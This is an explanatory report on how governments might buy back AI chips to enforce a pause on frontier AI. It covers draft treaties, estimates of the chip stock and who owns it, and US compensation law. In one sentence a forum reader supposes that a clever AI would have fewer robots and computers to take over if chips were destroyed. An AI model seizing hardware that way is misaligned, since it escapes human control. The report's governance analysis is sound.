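# Government buybacks of AI chips: how they could work, what they would cost, and what nuclear and vehicle buybacks show

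## What a chip buyback is and who has proposed one

In a buyback of AI chips, a government would pay owners to hand over the specialised processors that companies use to train and run advanced AI. The buyback would be part of a pause, meaning an agreed halt or limit on training more capable AI models, or of a cap on the world's computing power. No government has adopted such a programme, and nobody appears to have published a detailed design for one. The existing proposals are a few sentences each. Most of the evidence on how a chip buyback might work comes from government programmes that paid for other things to be taken out of circulation, such as missiles, bomb-grade uranium, old cars and guns.

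### AI chips and the problem a pause leaves

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, a type of chip first developed for video games) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model using a very large body of data. Thousands of chips can share that work if they exchange results quickly, so owners pack them close together in data centres, where one site can also supply the electricity and cooling.

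A buyback could exclude phones and laptops because they are a poor substitute for AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay, slow communication and limited memory make each device's chip far less useful than its raw speed suggests. The largest successful training run across scattered sites reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and even that run used AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

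Analysts measure different AI chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, so a chip that does the same arithmetic twice as fast counts as two. MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task.) An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. The installed base (all AI chips sold so far that still work) amounts to many millions of H100-equivalents.

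A pause would forbid certain uses of these chips but leave them in working order. A draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, would ban training runs that reach 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. According to the treaty's notes, 16 H100s would need two years to complete a run of that size, under realistic but optimistic assumptions. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s, the contents of one very large data centre, would need less than three hours. Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, but too little to offset this difference. If a pause ended, or one party broke it, whoever held the big data centres could be training at full scale almost at once.

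Better software would make the same chips more dangerous over time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that models trained with a fixed amount of computation rapidly become more capable as algorithms and data improve. Unless a pause also stopped research on algorithms and data, chips left idle for five years could train more capable models at the end than at the start. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months, so the chip stocks of both countries matter.

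Most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Many of the owners are hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centres. A buyback would therefore often pay a company that rents chips out, while the developer that trains models on them would lose access without being paid.

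### Four ways to deal with the existing stock

Governments that wanted to stop the AI chips already installed from undoing a pause could buy the chips, buy the companies that hold them, take the chips without paying, or leave them with their owners and carry out inspections.

| Option | What happens | Who owns the chips afterwards | What the original owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyback | Owners hand over chips, by choice or under a law that requires it | The government, until it disposes of them | A payment for the chips |
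| Buyout | The government purchases a whole company or facility, chips included | The government | The price of the business |
| Seizure without payment | The government takes the chips by law or by force | The government | Nothing |
| Consolidation | Chips stay in, or move to, a few declared and inspected facilities | Usually the same owner | Continued use within the rules |

A buyback differs from a buyout mostly in price. A chip's market value as hardware falls as newer models appear. A company's price also includes its buildings, its contracts and, above all, the profits investors expect from it. A government that shut down a chip-maker or an AI developer and compensated its shareholders would be paying for those expected profits.

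A government that bought its companies' chips and stored them could still use them to break an international pause agreement, and governments are the parties most able to break one. The purchase would therefore do little to reassure other countries unless the government also destroyed the chips or allowed outside inspection.

### The proposals

The nearest thing to an explicit proposal comes from David Krueger, an AI safety researcher. In April 2026, Krueger argued for dismantling the whole supply chain for AI computing: the chips, the factories that make them, and related technology such as the lithography machines that print their circuits. Government buyouts would compensate companies, and buybacks would pay people who handed over unaccounted-for chips, "perhaps with a big mark-up".

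Krueger thus uses "buyback" more narrowly than usual. Buyouts would deal with well-known companies, while buybacks would bring forward the remaining chip holders. The mark-up makes sense on that reading, because people with hidden chips have to be persuaded to come forward. Krueger did not specify a price, the eligible chip models, the source of funds or what would happen to the chips afterwards.

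A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario, described below, made a similar suggestion. Governments would stop production of advanced lithography machines and shut down the existing ones, so the world's stock of fast chips would shrink as old ones failed. Buying chips would speed this up, and the buyer could destroy them or use them for work unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulation. The comment gives as little detail as Krueger's essay, but unlike the essay, it suggests a use for the chips.

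MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, which Scher and colleagues wrote for its Technical Governance Team, proposes consolidating AI chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and monitor how owners used them. Any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of the monitoring and allow more kinds of use. MIRI's summary of all fifteen articles does not mention any payment to owners.

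According to the treaty notes on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, as long as their owners ran only permitted work such as older AI models. Smaller groups of chips might have to move to a bigger facility, and their owners would keep using them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The notes describe this as the only feasible course at present short of destroying all existing chips, because the security features in current chips are too limited for remote control. They add that two to five years of development might change that.

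Consolidation leaves the chips intact, so MIRI's draft needs provisions for a country that changes its mind. If the governing council confirmed a violation, it could require the offender to give up AI hardware, which is the closest the draft comes to seizure. A country that wished to withdraw would have to give twelve months' notice, and during that year the other parties could act to ensure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. Both provisions depend on the cooperation of a government that has already decided to leave or cheat, a problem that destroying the chips in advance would avoid.

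The third set of plans comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. The group recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and find nearly all the existing ones, using sales records and the heavy power demand of large data centres. They then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side can send auditors to check on the other. Existing companies still train and sell models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together. Alexander does not mention buying the chips from their owners.

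A buyback would conflict with Plan A, which needs the chips. Its designers want to use large numbers of AI systems, about as capable as the most gifted people, to work out how to make superintelligence safe. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, told Semafor. The stock of computing power would therefore keep growing during the agreement, and critics have focused on this. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, it would increase about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040, while software stopped improving from around 2030. Forethought accepts that the extra computing power could help with safety. But if the deal broke down, the same chips would greatly speed up an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI. A smaller stock would make a breakdown less dangerous, which is the main strategic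 argument for removing chips.

The AI Futures Project also sketched a shutdown, Plan S, in less detail. Buying chips for destruction would fit more naturally there.

### Would fewer chips make hidden ones more valuable?

In the online discussion of the scenario, one reader asked the AI Futures Project why governments with enough political will for Plan A should not dismantle the chip supply chain instead. The reader suggested destroying a large part of the existing GPUs, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and dispersing the teams that know how to build them. The reader expected that if the agreement later collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again, which would leave time to revive the deal.

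Someone apparently from the project's side replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But they said a secret project with 100,000 GPUs might gain a great deal of advantage in a world without legal data centres, whereas it would gain little in a world full of them. They gave the example of such a project in 2040 that, after a decade of secretly improving its algorithms, was a few years away from automating AI research while official negotiations dragged on.

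If there are ten million declared chips, 100,000 hidden ones are about 1% of the total, but if the declared chips are removed, the hidden ones are nearly all that is left. Neither side in the exchange applied this reasoning to buybacks, but it implies that a programme which collected only visible chips would raise the strategic value of every chip it missed, and probably the black-market price as well. Krueger's mark-up would have to compete with both.

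The reader who had proposed dismantling was less worried about secret projects and put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70%. The reader added that most GPUs break after about five years of use, and that a secret project would have no source of new ones. A clever AI would also have fewer robots and computers to take over in a world that had given them up. Someone else objected that each great power could still gain from cheating, however much it feared AI. The reply was that countries sometimes keep their word against their immediate interest.

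The 70% is a guess, and the five-year lifetime is only the reader's understanding. If that lifetime is roughly right, it weakens the 2040 story considerably, because most chips hidden in 2030 would have failed by then unless the project had set spares aside or run the chips lightly. Hidden stock would be most dangerous in the first few years after a purchase, when the chips still worked and the legal competition had just disappeared.

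### Whether to pay at all

Owners who receive a fair price have less reason to fight. The reader who proposed dismantling the supply chain thought that one of the main political barriers to any such plan would be the initial fall in share prices and the resulting outcry from industry. Payment would soften both. It could also save time, because companies that accept an offer do not spend years in court trying to block it. Payment may be nearly essential for chips that the authorities cannot find, because owners who expect to lose them for nothing do better by hiding them, whereas a good price gives owners a reason to declare them. Governments may also have to pay by law, since the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and many other countries have similar rules.

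The obvious objection is the cost to the public, which would run to hundreds of billions of dollars for a large share of the installed base. The amount depends heavily on which losses the government agrees to compensate. In the same online discussion, the reader who favoured dismantling first guessed that it would cost at most twice as much as the market losses from Plan A. After another participant objected that a delay of a century is far worse for investors than a delay of ten years, the reader revised the estimate, putting the initial crash under Plan A at 30% to 50% of the crash under full dismantling. These estimates are of losses in company value, and owners would know that a buyback that paid only for hardware would cover a fraction of them.

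A buyback would also pay the most to the companies with the largest stocks of chips, and many supporters of a pause believe those companies created the danger. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* opposes public support for the industry on the grounds that the US government has already begun to rescue it through direct investment and tax subsidies for data centres. A buyback would pay the industry to shrink rather than to keep going, but the objection still partly applies, because taxpayers could end up buying chips they had already helped to pay for. Companies that expected a generous offer might also order more chips before the buyback opened.

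These objections are strongest against paying for chips in large, known data centres that could continue doing permitted work. Their owners would keep the hardware and some of the income from it, and inspectors could reach the chips without the government buying them. The case for payment is stronger where the chips are to be destroyed, since the owner would lose both the hardware and the income, or where only the owner knows the chips exist.

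### Earlier programmes

None of the programmes that offer evidence on these questions dealt with computing hardware, so any lesson they hold for chips is an analogy.

From 1991, the United States paid to dismantle missiles, bombers and submarines in the former Soviet Union under the Nunn–Lugar programme. In Project Sapphire, in 1994, it bought about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in nuclear bombs, from Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Under the Megatons to Megawatts deal, which ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted uranium from its warheads into fuel for power stations and sold it to the United States.

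After banning certain types of guns, Australia bought hundreds of thousands of them from their owners in 1996 and 1997. In 2009, the US "cash for clunkers" scheme gave drivers a credit towards a new car if they traded in an old one that used a lot of fuel. Dealers then had to destroy the old car's engine.

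## Deciding which chips to buy and counting them

A government buying AI chips has to define which ones it will pay for. It could list specific models, set a minimum computing power per chip, or include every chip in any cluster above a certain size (a cluster is a group of chips connected to share work). The fastest AI chips are more than ten times as fast as the slowest, which are no faster than a good gaming computer, so the definition largely determines who the programme affects.

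### Model, computing power or cluster size

A list of chip models would be the simplest rule to run. Owners can read the model name off the chip or the invoice, and officials can set a price for each model. But designers keep producing new models, sometimes to get around a rule. When the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia began selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, modified versions of its A100 and H100. The US government banned those exports a year later. Nvidia followed with the H20, a much weaker chip, and the government banned its export to China in April 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data, these versions made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales while their export was legal. A buyback list would need similar revisions, and until officials made them, owners of unlisted models could keep them. A very long list would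 cover too much, including the single old A100 on a researcher's desk.

A buyback that set a minimum computing power per chip would cover new chip models automatically. Officials could express the minimum in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Developers now widely use 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format, to train and run AI models. Each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts it as 2.53 H100-equivalents.

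This rule works badly at the lower end. MIRI estimates that a typical gaming computer has a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity. Several AI chips fall in the same range, including the H20 (0.15), Google's TPU v5e (0.20) and the A100 (0.32). A minimum of one H100-equivalent would leave out every TPU v5e. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, Google acquired about 2.3 million of them between late 2022 and the end of 2024, equal in computing power to about 450,000 H100s. A minimum low enough to include them would also cover many gaming computers.

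Cluster size is a better guide to danger, because training a capable model takes many chips working together, whatever their individual speed. The draft treaties described above put the line at 16 H100-equivalents. The arithmetic assumes that a training run uses half of each chip's rated speed:

- 16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
- 10²² operations at that rate take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
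- 10²⁴ operations take about 63 million seconds, or two years

The treaty on the book's website would leave training runs below 10²² operations unregulated, put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under oversight, and ban larger ones. Somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could quickly complete a run large enough to require oversight, but would struggle to reach the banned size. The drafters left room to lower the threshold from 16 chips to 8, which would double the time needed to reach either limit, and they might have to do so as algorithms improve.

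The threshold spares gaming hardware because nobody reaches it by accident. On MIRI's estimate, an owner would have to connect roughly 50 to 160 ordinary gaming computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and very few individuals own that many. The number of chips that puts an owner over the line depends heavily on the model:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Smallest cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
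|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 107 chips |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 81 chips |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 51 chips |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 25 chips |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 17 chips |
| Google TPU v7 | about 2.3 | 7 chips |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 7 chips |

Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. One rack of GB200s comes to 182 H100-equivalents, more than eleven times the threshold, so almost any business that bought the newest chips in racks would be covered.

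A cluster rule also has gaps. A company could avoid it by keeping 1,600 H100s in a hundred separate rooms, 16 to a room. The chips would be much less useful for training while they were apart, but the owner could bring them together if a pause collapsed. The treaty would have governments make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, and its drafters expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the clusters. The rule would also cover machines that have nothing to do with frontier AI. For example, it would cover a university department with three eight-chip H100 servers, even if the department used them only to model proteins.

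A buyback would probably need more than one of these rules. Cluster size could determine who has to sell or declare chips, and a list of chip models could set the price of each. Owners below the threshold could sell single chips voluntarily through a standing offer. Officials could also start with the largest sites and work down. The drafters considered this for their own plan, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents covered in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. They noted that a staged timetable gives countries more chances to hide chips.

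### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. Nvidia reports its data-centre division's revenue from "compute", which means chips and servers without most of the networking equipment. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch assumes that 95% to 99% of such revenue is from hardware, splits it between chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by an average price.

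By a rough calculation, Nvidia sold about 2.8 million H100s and similar H200s that year. This assumes that 97% of the $102.3 billion was hardware, that these chips made up 80% of that, and that they sold for an average of $28,200. Epoch's more careful quarterly estimates add up to about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

The price and the split between models are both uncertain, so Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and reports the median and a range containing 90% of the results. For the last quarter of 2024, the estimate for H100s and H200s is 681,000, with a range of 580,000 to 797,000. For the TPU v5e in the same quarter, it is 301,000, with a range of 184,000 to 443,000, which is much wider relative to the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges run from about two-thirds of the median to one and a half times it.

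Nvidia has provided one direct check on Epoch's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures are close, but the Blackwell gap of 460,000 chips equals about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly the computing power of all the AI chips that Chinese companies are known to own.

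The evidence for other designers is thinner. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, so Epoch starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and estimates a price from the cost of making each chip. It relies mainly on a company disclosure for Amazon's Trainium2 and on outside analysts for Huawei. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists large revisions to these estimates. In January 2026, Epoch raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after changing its assumptions about Google's production. In March, it cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because of Amazon's disclosure.

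To work out who owns the chips, Epoch AI credits every TPU to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon and every Huawei chip to China. Nvidia's customers are harder to separate, so Epoch's *Methodology* for its ownership data combines analysts' estimates for each company, the companies' capital spending, and Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. This method attributes about 21% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre sales to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% to Oracle.

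These methods are good enough to estimate a budget, but not to determine how many chips are in a particular building. A government would therefore need a law requiring owners to report their holdings before it could settle any payments.

### The total, and how much of it is new

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The total in H100-equivalents is similar. Epoch put it at "more than 15 million" in January 2026, but its later figures imply about 20 million at the end of 2025, since Google's roughly 5 million were about a quarter of the world's stock and Nvidia's sales of over 13 million were about two-thirds.

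In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by the middle of 2026 and about 48 million by early December. The December figure is an extrapolation, and if it has the same margin of error as Epoch's individual estimates, it could be anywhere from about 32 million to 72 million. A buyback designed around the January 2026 figure would be about a third of the size needed.

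Most of this computing power is in recent chips. The table below uses Epoch's estimates, converted to H100-equivalents where Epoch gives only the number of chips. The rows cover different periods and do not add up to a total.

| Chips | Period | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2022–2023 | 0.9 million | 0.3 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | To October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4.3 million |
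| Nvidia H20 | 2024 only | 1.0 million | 0.14 million |
| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | To October 2025 | 2.5 million | 6.4 million |
| Google TPUs, all versions | To end of 2025 | – | Almost 4 million (3.1–4.5 million) |
| Amazon Trainium2 | To early 2026 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million |

Nvidia's sales in 2026 have added mostly to the Blackwell row. Epoch AI noted that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, had produced no recorded revenue by the quarter that ended in July. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s in computing power. Based on the extrapolated total, the H100s and H200s that dominated the industry in 2024 now provide only about 9% of the world's AI computing power, and the A100s sold since 2022 provide less than 1%.

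Progress reported as a number of chips would therefore be easy to misread. Buying all of the nearly one million H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 would remove less computing power than buying 60,000 GB200s. The H100-equivalent is only approximate, because it leaves out memory and software, which affect how well a chip does a given job. Epoch AI notes that the conversion is most accurate for training, the use a pause would restrict.

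### Chips that have failed or retired

Epoch does not subtract broken or discarded chips. It puts their typical lifespan at three to six years, so some of the A100s sold in 2022 are probably gone, but this hardly affects the total. The Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch's data for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If they had all failed, the stock would be 8% smaller at the end of 2025 and about 3% smaller in December 2026.

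Chips usually stop being used to train frontier models before they fail. Epoch found that for leading chips released since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. After that, owners can still use the chip for smaller models or to serve customers. A buyer would have to test the chips it received, since owners could otherwise hand in dead chips and be paid for working ones.

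Epoch's sales data leave out new chips that are still unsold in the chip companies' warehouses. Delivered chips can also sit unused for weeks or months before anyone switches them on. Officials who counted only working data centres would overlook both groups, which are the newest and fastest chips. Epoch's totals also omit gaming cards and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although those two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

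### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in all other countries combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures draw on customs records and include chips that China makes itself. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report also says that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. An average chip in China therefore has roughly half the computing power of an average chip elsewhere, so if both countries gave up the same number of chips, the United States would give up about twice as much computing power as China.

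Counting by owner makes China's share smaller. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. The newsletter post *Weekly* quotes a New York Times figure of about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for their holdings. Epoch's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, which it estimates separately at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate brings China's total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world total, close to the share in the customs data.

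A chip's location matters to a buyer mainly because it determines whose law applies. The US government could far more easily require an owner to sell a chip located in Texas than one that an American company keeps in Malaysia or Norway. But location is a poor guide to who benefits from a chip. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many systems can be used remotely through cloud services, so a developer in one country can train a model on chips in another.

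### Owners, users and lenders

Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The H100-equivalents below apply Epoch's shares to a total of 20 million:

| Owner | Share at end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 25% | About 5 million |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | About 46% | About 9 million |
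| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% | About 1.2 million |
| Everyone else | About 24% | About 5 million |

A government could therefore buy most of the stock from five sellers, all subject to American law. This concentration also gives each seller considerable bargaining power. If the programme failed to agree terms with Google, for example, a quarter of the world's computing power would remain in place.

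The developers that rent these chips would mostly not take part in the negotiations. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents (range 1.25 million to 2.19 million) and Anthropic more than a million, and cloud companies owned virtually all of them. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the first Colossus data centre in Tennessee and Anthropic as the user. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so a buyer would also need to settle what happens to a tenant whose lease has years to run.

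Many of the big owners' chips do work that has little to do with frontier models. Google and Meta use theirs to choose advertisements and recommend content, and Google's also serve outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* makes the same point about the whole industry, though Epoch expects that OpenAI and Anthropic could use a much larger share within a few years. Buying all large clusters would therefore disrupt many services that a pause has no reason to stop. But if the government bought only the chips now used for frontier training, owners could move other chips into that work.

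Legal ownership is more complicated than the table suggests. Epoch assigns chips to companies informally and warns against using its figures for financial purposes. Outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures, and other sites serve as security for loans. This kind of finance is spreading. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has joined with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and it closed the first $35 billion in June. A government that bought such chips might owe the money to a fund and its lenders, and it would need their consent as well as the operator's.

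### The long tail of small owners

At the end of 2025, owners outside the five hyperscalers and China held about 5 million H100-equivalents. Two large companies, xAI (now owned by SpaceX) and CoreWeave, held a good part of these. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", one of the newer, smaller cloud providers that concentrate on AI. Epoch AI's *FAQ* puts CoreWeave's active data-centre capacity at 850 megawatts and describes it as probably a larger owner than xAI. At the ratio of computing power to electricity that Epoch estimates for OpenAI, 850 megawatts would support up to about 750,000 H100-equivalents. If the two companies together held 1 million to 1.5 million, smaller owners held about 3.5 million to 4 million, or nearly a fifth of the world total.

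That estimate is weak because it comes from subtracting much larger numbers from the total. If the hyperscalers held 76% of the total rather than 71%, the tail would shrink by 1 million. A range of 2 million to 6 million seems reasonable for the end of 2025. If the tail has grown as fast as the rest of the stock, the central estimate is now about 9 million.

The tail includes at least dozens of other neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and computing projects backed by governments outside the United States. It probably also includes most of the smuggled chips, because Nvidia's accounts would show a sale to a buyer in a third country and Epoch would have no reason to assign that sale to China. On the central estimate, Chinese owners may hold close to a fifth of the tail, and an American offer would not reach them.

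Public records identify only a small part of these holdings. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) tracked 460,904 Hopper chips in known clusters, about 10% of those sold, and 41,208 A100s, about 5% of those sold since 2022. Many of the untracked chips belong to the hyperscalers, and officials could easily find these by asking the companies. To find smaller owners, officials would have to start with invoices from the companies that assemble and distribute servers.

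Epoch doesn't break down the tail by size of owner, so the number of chips below the 16-unit threshold is unknown. Even a small share would mean a lot of paperwork. If 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 was in groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, 200,000 H100-equivalents were spread across at least 12,500 separate places. Together, they would have matched the largest AI data centre in the world as of February 2025.

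## Choosing between a voluntary offer and compulsory purchase

A government can make an offer that owners are free to refuse, or pass a law that makes them sell. A voluntary offer could open as soon as the legislature funded it, and owners who accepted the price would have no reason to sue. But the owners who valued their chips most, probably including those with the largest training clusters, would be the most likely to refuse. Refusing would also become more profitable as others sold, because the shrinking supply would raise rental prices for the chips still in use. A large owner such as Google could hold out until the end and ask for far more than the first sellers got.

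Compulsory purchase lets the government buy chips from owners who refuse to sell, but it brings lawsuits and gives owners a stronger reason to hide chips or move them abroad before the law takes effect. Some sellers might still prefer it. Directors of a public company would find it hard to accept a price below what the chips could earn unless a legal order left them no choice. An order would also often excuse a cloud company from its contracts with tenants, since many commercial contracts release a party that the government prevents from fulfilling them.

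A government could combine the two by making a voluntary offer for a few weeks and then compelling the remaining owners to sell. For this to work, the early price would have to be higher than the compulsory one. US law sets a minimum for the compulsory price, so the early offer would need to include a bonus.

### When US law requires payment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which courts usually measure as the property's market value on the date of the taking. Owners can sue for the money afterwards, so a dispute over price need not delay the handover. Under a 1931 statute, the government can take land by filing a declaration and depositing its estimate of the price with a court. Title passes at once, and the court settles the final figure later. Congress could write a similar procedure for chips.

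The clearest precedent for requiring owners to hand over goods is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). To support raisin prices, the government required growers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one of the years at issue. The Horne family refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a civil penalty. A lower court sided with the government, partly because it thought the Constitution protected personal property less than land. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the government must pay for goods it physically takes. According to Justia's case summary, *Horne v. Dep’t of Agriculture* (2015), the Court also refused to treat the raisins as a fair exchange for permission to sell the rest of the crop. A chip law would probably meet the same objection if it made companies give up some of their chips without payment in return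 for a licence to run the others.

Rules that only restrict what owners may do with their property are much less likely to require payment. In *Penn Central* (1978), New York City had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it. The Supreme Court found no taking, since the company could still run the station and earn a reasonable return. Following that case, courts still consider how much a rule costs the owner, how far it upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and whether the government has physically intruded or merely regulated. A year later, in *Andrus v. Allard*, traders in Native American artefacts challenged a ban on selling objects that contained eagle feathers, including objects they had acquired before the ban. The ban prevented the most profitable use of their stock, but the traders lost because they could still keep the objects,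 give them away or charge people to see them.

A wartime order to close gold mines is closer still to a ban on AI training. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, hoping that miners and machinery would move to metals the war effort needed more. The owners kept their mines and sued for the lost income. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had not occupied or used the mines.

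In war, the US government can sometimes destroy private property without paying for it. As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil terminals belonging to Caltex and other companies. The government later paid for the fuel and transport equipment but not for the terminals, and the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) that it did not have to. The government might rely on *Caltex* if it destroyed a data centre to stop an attack already under way, but the case would give little support to a purchase programme planned over months.

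### The bump-stock cases

A ban on possession falls between a handover and a restriction on use, and American judges disagree about whether the government must pay owners when it imposes one. The main recent cases concern bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. After a gunman used them to kill 58 people in 2017, Maryland and the federal government each banned them without compensating owners.

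Maryland owners of bump stocks and similar devices challenged the state's ban in *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan*. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2020, over one judge's dissent, because the state had not made them hand the devices to the government or to anyone else.

The federal rule gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or leave them at an office of the federal firearms agency. In 2019 a trial court rejected the owners' first claims for payment too, relying on the police power, the principle that a government need not pay when it removes contraband or dangerous goods to protect the public. The Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, points out that every Supreme Court case the rule cited on this question concerned state law.

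The appeals court ruled on a narrower ground in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). The owners accepted that the rule validly applied the existing ban on machine guns (opinion text, FindLaw). The court reasoned that this 1986 ban had limited their ownership from the day they bought the devices. One judge agreed with the result but would have relied on the police power (Fed Circuit Blog, 2021).

In 2024 the Supreme Court decided in *Garland v. Cargill* that bump stocks are not machine guns, contrary to the assumption behind *McCutchen*, and the trial court then reopened the claims. In the latest decision, *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. The United States*, Judge Smith (2026) allowed the manufacturer Slide Fire to seek payment for more than 85,000 bump stocks it had destroyed. Slide Fire values them at $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $100 million in total. Smith rejected the government's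 argument that an order to destroy or surrender goods is not a physical taking. The company can also seek the cost of destroying the devices and the lost value of its patents. Smith has not yet awarded anything, and the government could still win.

### Three possible chip rules

No court has ruled on a compulsory purchase or ban of AI chips, so the last column of this table is inferred from the cases above.

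| Rule | Closest cases | Would the US government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners must hand their chips to the government | *Horne* | Almost certainly, at market value |
| Owners may no longer possess the chips | *Maryland Shall Issue*, *McCutchen*, the 2026 bump-stock ruling | Unsettled, but probably for chips bought before the ban |
| Owners keep the chips but may not use them for large training runs | *Penn Central*, *Allard*, *Central Eureka* | Probably not |

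If the government took the chips, it would owe their owners compensation, but it might owe nothing to the companies renting them. During the First World War, it requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer, Omnia, lost a contract to buy steel below the market price. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so Omnia received no compensation. A developer that rents computing power as a cloud service might be in the same position. One that leases particular machines would have a better claim, because courts treat some leases as property.

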